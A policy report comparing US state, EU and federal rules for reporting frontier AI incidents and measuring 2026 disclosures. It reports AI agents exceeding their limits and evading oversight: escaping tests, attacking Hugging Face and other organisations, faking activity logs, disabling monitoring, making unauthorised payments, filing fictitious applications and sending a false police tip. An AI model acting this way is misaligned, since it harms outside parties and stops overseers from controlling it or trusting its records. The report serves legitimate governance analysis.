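California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, applies to frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public database of AI laws, there are four kinds:

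- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

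A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Because the threshold applies to single incidents, 600 unconnected thefts of $2 million each by a model would not reach it, although they would total $1.2 billion.

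The first and third kinds require a death or an injury. If a spy copied the complete weights of a frontier model, the company would not have to tell California unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

The second kind is ambiguous. On a narrow reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or the damage passes $1 billion. On a broader reading, a company must report any harm that follows from such a risk, even a small theft by a model that could have stolen far more. It is unclear whether this kind includes the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The law does not settle which reading is correct, and a company that wants to report little will prefer the narrow one.

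Only the fourth kind covers events in which nothing has yet gone wrong outside the company, so it is the closest the law comes to requiring reports of near misses. The exception for tests looks narrow. If a model unexpectedly hides its actions from the monitoring software during a test of its hacking skills, the company may have to report it, because the test was not designed to elicit deception. But the company also has to judge whether the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and if it is unsure, it can easily decide that it does not.

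The invented cases below show how the definition works.

| Event | Must the developer report it to California? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No |
| A model that escapes its developer's control injures one person | Yes |
| An unsupervised model steals $5 million from a bank | Only on the broad reading of the second kind |
| A model secretly disables its own activity log during ordinary work | Yes, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
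| A model does the same in a test designed to see whether it would | No |
| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and police arrest the user before he makes anything | Probably not, because no harm has resulted |

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same definition. New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, lets the state office that enforces it consider further reporting requirements by regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but the list of definitions it must review does not include "critical safety incident".

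### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed the same limit, to apply only once an incident had definitely happened, and that legislators negotiated a stricter rule. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section now in the state's code, gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to have a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from a reasonable belief.

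Suppose software flags odd behaviour on 1 March. On 3 March engineers read the logs and reasonably conclude that the model deceived them in a way that meets the legal definition, and on 20 March an investigation confirms it. New York and Illinois would require a report by 6 March. California's deadline would be 18 March if the engineers "discovered" the incident when they read the logs, or 4 April if they did so only when the investigation ended. California's law does not define "discovered". A company therefore has a reason to investigate slowly in California, but not in New York, where waiting for certainty does not delay the deadline.

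All three states also give a developer 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be the office that collects incident reports.

None of the deadlines starts for an incident that nobody notices, and the laws do not directly require developers to search for incidents. They indirectly require it of large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. Illinois will not require the framework until 2028. A company can still write a framework that commits it to very little searching.

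### What the state receives

A report to any of the three states can be very short. California's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The law does not require the report to include logs, a cause, or a plan to prevent a repeat. A developer that later learns more may file an amended report but does not have to.

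This leaves room for a report like Cruise's, which disclosed its robotaxi crash but omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A report that left out the worst part of an incident might break that rule, but someone would have to discover the omission before the rule could be enforced.

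Large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree. These summaries help a regulator see dangers inside a company before a model is on sale, but they give the company's own view of its risks, and the laws don't require them to list incidents or near misses.

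In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. They conclude that California still needs to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents and to decide how to sort what it receives. One co-author has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic, so the group knows the subject well but is not entirely independent of it.

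### Confidentiality without immunity

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so journalists and competitors can't obtain them by request. Each state will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary every year or send one to its legislature. California's first is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. There are so few frontier developers that informed readers may still guess which company was involved in an incident, so the states may publish very little detail.

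The exemptions stop the public from requesting the reports, but the laws do not expressly bar a person injured by a model from demanding a copy in a lawsuit. American hospitals get stronger protection for what they send to patient safety organisations.

The laws also offer developers no immunity. A state can use a report as evidence against the company that sent it, and reporting one violation does not waive the fine for another that the report reveals, such as ignoring the company's own safety framework. By contrast, pilots who report to NASA get use immunity and, under certain conditions, a waiver of the penalty.

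The laws also differ in who receives the reports. In aviation, reports multiplied when they went to an agency that could not punish anyone. California comes closest to this model, because Cal OES cannot sue developers, although it may pass reports to other agencies. New York's reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider sending them to the attorney general. Illinois requires developers to report to both the attorney general and the emergency management agency, so the only official who can sue over unreported incidents receives every report.

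Distrust of the recipient may matter less for companies than it did for pilots. A company with a legal duty to report cannot openly decline because it distrusts the recipient. But it can ask its lawyers whether an event meets the definition of a reportable event, and they will probably read that definition more narrowly if the report goes to a prosecutor.

### Fines

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation. In New York and Illinois, the limit is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each one after that. If each omission counts as one violation, a developer that hid two incidents from all three states would face at most $10 million in penalties.

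These fines are small for the companies concerned. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If such a company thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine for hiding one incident from California is at most $100,000, which may be less than it would spend on lawyers after reporting. Misleading investors or the public could cost it far more under other laws. None of the three laws lets a state suspend a model because its developer hid an incident, the way California suspended Cruise's permits.

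Large and smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but under these laws only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. The Paypers (2026) says New York's reporting duty covers only large developers, which misstates the law but is close to its practical effect.

New York is preparing to enforce its law. The state has opened an online portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). Large developers must register with the state or risk fines of $1,000 a day. Illinois has the same requirement. Registration should make a lack of reports somewhat easier to interpret, because each state will have a list of large developers and can see which have never reported anything. California's law has no register.

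### Employees and the public

If a company doesn't report a problem, its staff may still tell the state. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" for disclosing information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law on frontier AI. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 also bans contracts that forbid such disclosures.

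An employee who sues only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. A court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

The protection has gaps. An engineer on another team who discovers an incident is not a covered employee and has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protection applies to disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but not to Cal OES, the office that collects incident reports. Illinois does protect disclosures to its equivalent agency.

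SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more broadly in its employee protections than in its reporting requirements for companies. The employee definition covers all general-purpose models, not only those above the computing threshold, and includes theft of model weights that damages property without hurting anyone. Some employees may therefore be responsible for handling incidents that their employer does not have to report.

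Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must tell the employee every month what it has done, so the channel has to carry replies without revealing the employee's name. This avoids one weakness of anonymous hospital forms, whose senders never hear back. Directors and officers must see the reports at least every quarter, except for anyone accused in them. Illinois requires a similar channel, but its act does not include California's rules on proof and legal fees. New York's act has no section on employee protection, so employees there depend on the state's general laws.

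Members of the public can report too. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which links to the state's portal, invites them to submit critical safety incidents confidentially. All three states must review developers' reports, but only "may" review those from the public. An outsider who sees harm will rarely know whether it came from a loss of control or whether the model was above the computing threshold, so public reports will probably be most useful for checking what companies have left out.

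### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the findings, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

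The audits cover the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, but incident reporting is in a different section. An auditor could find unreported incidents while checking whether the company follows its own procedures for identifying incidents, but the act does not ask auditors to look for missing reports. Looking for missing reports made it possible to measure underreporting in hospitals.

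All three states can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it requires independent audits of both incident reporting and risk assessment, though the state's own act does not clearly require both.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident differently, as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious harm to one person's health can be enough, and the Act has no billion-dollar threshold.

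The Act has two reporting duties. The first applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", though the Act sets no specific number of days.

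The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, fills the gap. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Type of incident | Days to first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 |

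Signatories must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. This is stricter than the American laws, which require only one short statement. The Code mentions near misses only as background that may help explain a serious incident. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, but the Act's reporting duty still applies to it.

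The second duty applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Their providers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or sooner for deaths and disruption of infrastructure. The EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so this duty will have little effect before then.

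The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, hundreds of times what an American state could seek for a first violation. National authorities impose fines for high-risk systems.

EU officials must keep confidential business information secret, but the Act does not promise immunity to companies that report. It also largely excludes research and testing before a model or system reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the reporting duty covers models that a company uses only internally. The American laws explicitly cover such models.

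### The federal government

In a September Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. However, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice of some breaches of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach and no injured customer, may have no clear duty to disclose it.

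In late September the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes commitments to internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by company boards.

The administration took a firmer line after Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had, among other things, submitted fictitious visa applications to the State Department. RMF24's *Incydent z AI*, a Polish news report on the White House statement, says that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called notifying those affected and repairing the damage "not optional". The task force demanded immediate reporting and said it would not tolerate delays, but it did not specify a penalty.

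The statement is therefore better understood as a demand than a rule. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the task force, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration on 17 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The task force has 120 days from its creation on 4 October to make recommendations, so they are due at the start of February 2027. Companies may comply anyway to stay on good terms with the government, but the statement doesn't define an incident, so they have little guidance on what to send.

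In mid-September, Congress was still considering bills that would go further. One would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, according to Merken and Scarcella. This would cover many events that the state laws leave out because nobody was hurt. A Senate proposal would instead require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the commerce secretary ask for evidence that they had.

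### Comparing the regimes

The federal column describes the October statement and the voluntary accord, not a statute.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Only some deception by models | Only some deception by models | Only some deception by models | No | No | Undefined |
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, once in service | Undefined |
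| Testing | Yes, except deception that a test was designed to elicit | Same as California | Same as California | Largely excluded before release | Only tests in real-world conditions | Undefined |
| Immunity | No | No | No | No | No | None announced |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect business secrets | Officials must protect business secrets | Unspecified |
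| Penalties for silence | Up to $1 million, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | National fines | None specified |
| Audit | None required | None required | Yearly from 2028, but not clearly of incident reports | No routine audit; the Commission can investigate | No routine audit of incident reports; national authorities can investigate | Voluntary |

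## How much did frontier AI developers report in 2026?

California's reporting law had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but state officials concluded that it did not cover the attack. The incidents of 2026 therefore provide little evidence of whether companies obey the new mandates. They provide better evidence of how quickly developers notice what their models have done, and how often somebody else finds out first. Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI, which reporters, outside researchers and California's attorney general have investigated.

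### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each step. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

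OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day. OpenAI therefore took seven days after the attack ended to identify the likely cause.

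One day is fast, but Hugging Face had already gone public, so OpenAI probably could not have kept the cause hidden. In the model of the reporter's decision, the chance of discovery (p) was close to one. The case is therefore poor evidence of what a developer does when nobody else has seen the event.

OpenAI may also have had earlier warnings. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

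METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the attack. Their report therefore can't establish when OpenAI should have noticed the attack.

### Below California's threshold

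At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, the state office that collects incident reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The law's wording makes this conclusion easy to reach. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and there is no sign that this one did. The attack might still count as a catastrophic risk that materialised under the broad reading described in the previous section, but Snow's statement suggests that Cal OES prefers the narrow reading.

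The law's provision on deception is harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills. Snow spoke roughly two weeks before METR published its report, so he may not have known about the logs. Cal OES could still argue that the deception did not raise catastrophic risk enough for the provision to apply.

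Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the hearing it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when the legislature passed it. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A company with no reportable incidents complies by sending nothing, so a lack of reports doesn't show whether companies are following the law. Unless OpenAI reported voluntarily, Cal OES's first summary will leave out the best-known AI incident of the year.

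State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

OpenAI notified the authorities in the European Union, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. If the Code of Practice's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches started on 20 July for OpenAI, it would have expired on 25 July.

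The notice doesn't prove that EU law required one, because OpenAI had little to lose by telling regulators about an event already in the news. Still, the same attack led to a notice in Europe and no mandatory report in California, so any comparison of the two authorities' counts will reflect their definitions as well as the companies' conduct.

### Incidents that surfaced months later

Other incidents took much longer to become public. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki for software developers with posts. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports more than 15,000 edits, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers published the evidence on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged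 the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

On 16 September OpenAI began publishing reports of misalignment, its term for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. One of the first six described a model that uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the six reports during the previous six months. If that includes the October case, OpenAI noticed it at least four months after it happened.

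By mid-October, OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune report. The four newest entries dated from June, but OpenAI did not discover three of them until August or September. In one, an agent used a cryptocurrency wallet without authorisation to pay for something it needed.

In another June incident, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, according to California's complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private lawsuit by the charity Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups against five AI companies, cites a BBC report of 23 September on an Australian health database.

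Anthropic told the public on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The table shows each delay from event to publication, as a range where only the month of the event is known.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Delay | Who published it |
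|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: file uploaded to create a citation | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | 46–50 weeks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: break-ins during tests | From April 2026 | 30 July | 13–17 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: files shared between agents over the public internet | April | 16 September | 20–24 weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From mid-May | 4 September | About 16 weeks | Outside researchers |
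| OpenAI: Australian government data | June | 23 September or earlier | At most 12–16 weeks | BBC, among others |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | Mid-October | About 16 weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 3 days; 8 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI: checking model tried to upload fraudulent results | 6 October | Mid-October | Under two weeks | OpenAI |

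Most of the delay in disclosing the cryptocurrency payment came before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI found the payment in September, at least 67 days after it happened, and published within about six weeks. By contrast, OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks and published nothing until the researchers did. American state deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or reasonably believes one has occurred, so a company that finds a June incident in September could still report it on time.

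The short delay in the last row is weak evidence that OpenAI has become faster. Any October incident on a list compiled in mid-October must have a short delay, and the list omits any that OpenAI doesn't find until January. The study of drug withdrawals had the same problem with recently launched medicines. The whole table probably understates typical delays, since it can't include incidents that nobody has published yet.

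There is less evidence on other companies. Meta has also disclosed that its systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The Indian Express lists Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as companies that reported incidents months after they happened.

Anthropic's later cases include the fictitious visa applications that prompted the White House to demand immediate reporting, and a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder, which ABC News reported on 12 October. Google is a defendant in the private lawsuit, but the four incidents at the start of the complaint involved agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are not evidence about Google's record.

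### More than 80 losses of control

Only one figure allows even a rough comparison between what a developer knew and what it published. Bonta alleges in the state's complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. His press release says "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the number is higher than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found independently.

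If all 19 incidents on OpenAI's page in mid-October were among the 80 losses of control the company knew about, it had published at most 24% of them. This figure is crude because some entries on the page may not count as losses of control. One of the first six reports, for example, was about models hiding mistakes from users. If only ten of the 19 qualify, the share falls to 12%.

OpenAI may also have added reports between mid-October and the lawsuit, and ten more would raise the share to 36%. The figure of 19 is also uncertain, because Financiarul dates the earliest entry to January 2026, but OpenAI had already published the case from October 2025.

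Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created its disclosure framework, and that it would continue to share information with Bonta's office.

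Pusateri's answer about other labs is partly persuasive. Companies that search harder and publish more will look worse, as Tesla did in the crash data. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from documents that Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Those counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. But this point doesn't address the complaint that OpenAI withheld details of incidents it had already found.

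The 24% is not comparable to the underreporting rates for drugs and hospitals. No court has tested Bonta's allegations, and IBTimes UK points out that the 80 cases are the company's own, not separately confirmed attacks. The hospital studies counted only events that physicians had confirmed.

The unit of counting is also unclear. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which an analyst could count as one loss of control or as 700. NASA's survey of pilots had the same problem with near-collisions.

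A company can also report an incident to a regulator in confidence without ever publishing it, and OpenAI gave the attorney general's office a total without publishing every case. The hospital figures most comparable to the 24% are those for events that hospitals had already captured. In the inspector general's 2018 sample, hospitals reported 12 of 94 such events (13%) to Medicare or the states. Both percentages are shares of what an organisation already knew about, but their similarity doesn't support any further conclusion.

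Nobody knows the true total. The 80 covers only incidents that OpenAI had found or heard about by the time it answered the state. The private plaintiffs write that AI companies were reportedly investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. If, for example, OpenAI's agents had escaped its control 1,000 times, the company would have known about 8% of the events and published about 2%.

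The overlap method could in principle estimate the total by checking how many of the incidents found by outsiders OpenAI already knew about. It knew about the wiki but not about the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had found almost all of the 80 incidents itself, knowing about one of the two would imply a total of about 160. But even allowing only for chance, a sample of two is compatible with any total from 81 to about 6,000. The two lists also would not be independent, even if they were longer, because outsiders find only incidents that leave traces outside the company.

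METR warns that its database may omit incidents much more severe than those it lists, because companies did not report or did not catch them. Companies shared two of the listed incidents anonymously during an assessment in February and March 2026, so confidential reporting can bring in at least a few cases that firms do not want to publish under their own names.

### Where the reports were lost

The incidents failed to become reports at different steps of the reporting chain. The table places each one where the evidence is strongest.

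| Incident | Step that failed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, inside OpenAI | Noticed | OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face, in California | Recognised as reportable | Cal OES judged it below the threshold |
| German wiki | Recognised as reportable, or reported | OpenAI knew and chose not to disclose it |
| OpenAI's June cases | Noticed | OpenAI found three of the four only in August or September |
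| Anthropic's tests, Australian data | Noticed or reported | Publication came months later; the date of discovery would settle which |

Incidents often went unnoticed, even though computers log much of what agents do. A log helps only if a person or program checks it for the right thing. In one of the June cases, an agent took hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked it. The AI model assigned to judge the agent's answers did not consistently flag the unauthorised access, according to Financiarul.

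AI monitoring has a further weakness because the system being monitored may be able to interfere with it, which a catheter infection in a hospital cannot do. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If agents can do this, the events that most need a report are also among the most likely to go undetected.

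Someone also has to link an event to its cause, which requires information from both the affected organization and the developer. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but needed OpenAI to establish whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know what they had done until Hugging Face told it. In drug safety, a doctor can at least suspect the right medicine without the manufacturer's help. GovAI recommends making it easier to identify whose agent has acted, which would help link events to their causes.

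The wiki case is the clearest example of people failing to report something they knew had happened. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Hospital staff gave a similar reason for not reporting harm when they described it as a known complication. In both settings, a regulator who hears about a problem only once cannot tell how often it happens.

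Engadget cites a less flattering explanation from Reuters, that OpenAI kept quiet while it dealt with the reaction to the Hugging Face attack. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders would need the company's internal messages to tell them apart. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had reported it, and outsiders likewise cannot tell whether it already knew.

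OpenAI's framework addresses several of these steps. Any employee may flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives a target of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Clearer criteria should help staff recognise what counts as an incident, and the targets should reduce delay after they flag one.

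OpenAI has no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify someone outside the company. An attack on another organisation would probably be one of these cases, so the events that matter most to outsiders may have no deadline. Drug makers had a deadline, and they were late more often with reports of deaths than with other reports. OpenAI sets its own targets and faces no fine under the framework for missing them.

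## What does the record of other industries predict for AI incident mandates?

The record of medicine and aviation suggests that regulators will hear about only a small part of what goes wrong at frontier AI developers. This forecast is more reliable the more closely AI companies resemble the doctors, hospitals, pilots and manufacturers who produced that record.

### How good is the comparison?

The best-known underreporting figures describe individuals. Hazell and Shakir's median underreporting rate of 94% reflects thousands of doctors who failed to recognise a drug reaction or never got round to reporting it. The AI laws put the duty on a very small number of companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. A company with a legal department knows that the law exists and can find time for a short form,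 so the 94% figure is a poor guide to whether it will report incidents it has recognised.

Hospitals are a closer precedent, because they are organisations with legal duties to report. Staff must record a harm event, and administrators must then report it. In the inspector general's 2018 sample, hospitals had captured 35% of harm events, and they had reported five of the 15 captured events that Medicare or state rules covered. If those shares held for all reportable harm, about 12% of it reached the authorities. In the 2008 sample, the share could be measured directly for state rules, and it was 9% (three of 35). These samples are small, but they suggest that organisations with legal staff can leave almost as much harm unreported as individual doctors do. AI developers have the same two stages, since an engineer has to flag odd behaviour before a lawyer can decide whether to report it.

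Computer logs are the best reason to expect AI companies to find a larger share of their incidents than hospitals do, although often late. Reviewers can't find a patient's reaction that nobody wrote down, but an agent's actions usually leave a log, so a company can find a June incident in September, as OpenAI did.

Logs are more useful for linking an event to its cause when someone compares several of them. According to a reader's comment by Justin Philip Flores on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an agent called ROME escaped during training at Alibaba. A cloud firewall caught it, but the training team took it for an ordinary security problem until they matched the firewall's timestamps with the agent's records.

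AI companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet that pilots do not. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies have contributed so little to it because a frank written account of harm is exactly what a plaintiff's lawyer would demand. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting on the outcome. But drug makers also face lawsuits, and they still forward hundreds of thousands of reports a year. Fear of lawsuits probably matters most when the reporting rule is vague and nobody outside the company knows about the event.

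Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams and pesticides, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They doubt that aviation's voluntary reporting system would suit AI, because AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. AI developers also have almost no unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, and a cooperative relationship with their regulator could turn into capture.

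The Federal Railroad Administration modeled a confidential reporting system on aviation's ASRS and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Those 23 may employ far more than 3% of rail workers, so the share of companies may understate the system's reach. Still, NASA's reputation was not enough to bring in most companies when joining was voluntary.

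New definitions also give companies room to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how some carmakers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers when federal rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. One later recalled vehicles for a problem it had denied was a safety issue. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

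Some events are reported at high rates. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's systems, far more than in any of the hospital studies. At least ten other sources added to the main system, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports. A bird strike is easy to recognise, several people may see the evidence, and nobody is to blame. An AI agent's intrusion into someone else's server is just as easy to recognise once someone sees it, but the developer may be at fault and may be the only one who knows about it.

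### Six predictions

The percentages below are judgements about the laws as they stood in November 2026, and they could soon become hard to test because those laws may change. California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs officials to recommend a wider definition of a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post, describes a federal bill, FRONTIER, that would require incident reports and override parts of state law.

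| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will have sent California fewer than five mandatory reports for 2026 | 85% | A count of five or more in the summary due from 1 January 2027 |
| After the next widely publicised incident, other developers will disclose more incidents, many of them months old | 80% | No rise within six months, or a rise made up mostly of new events |
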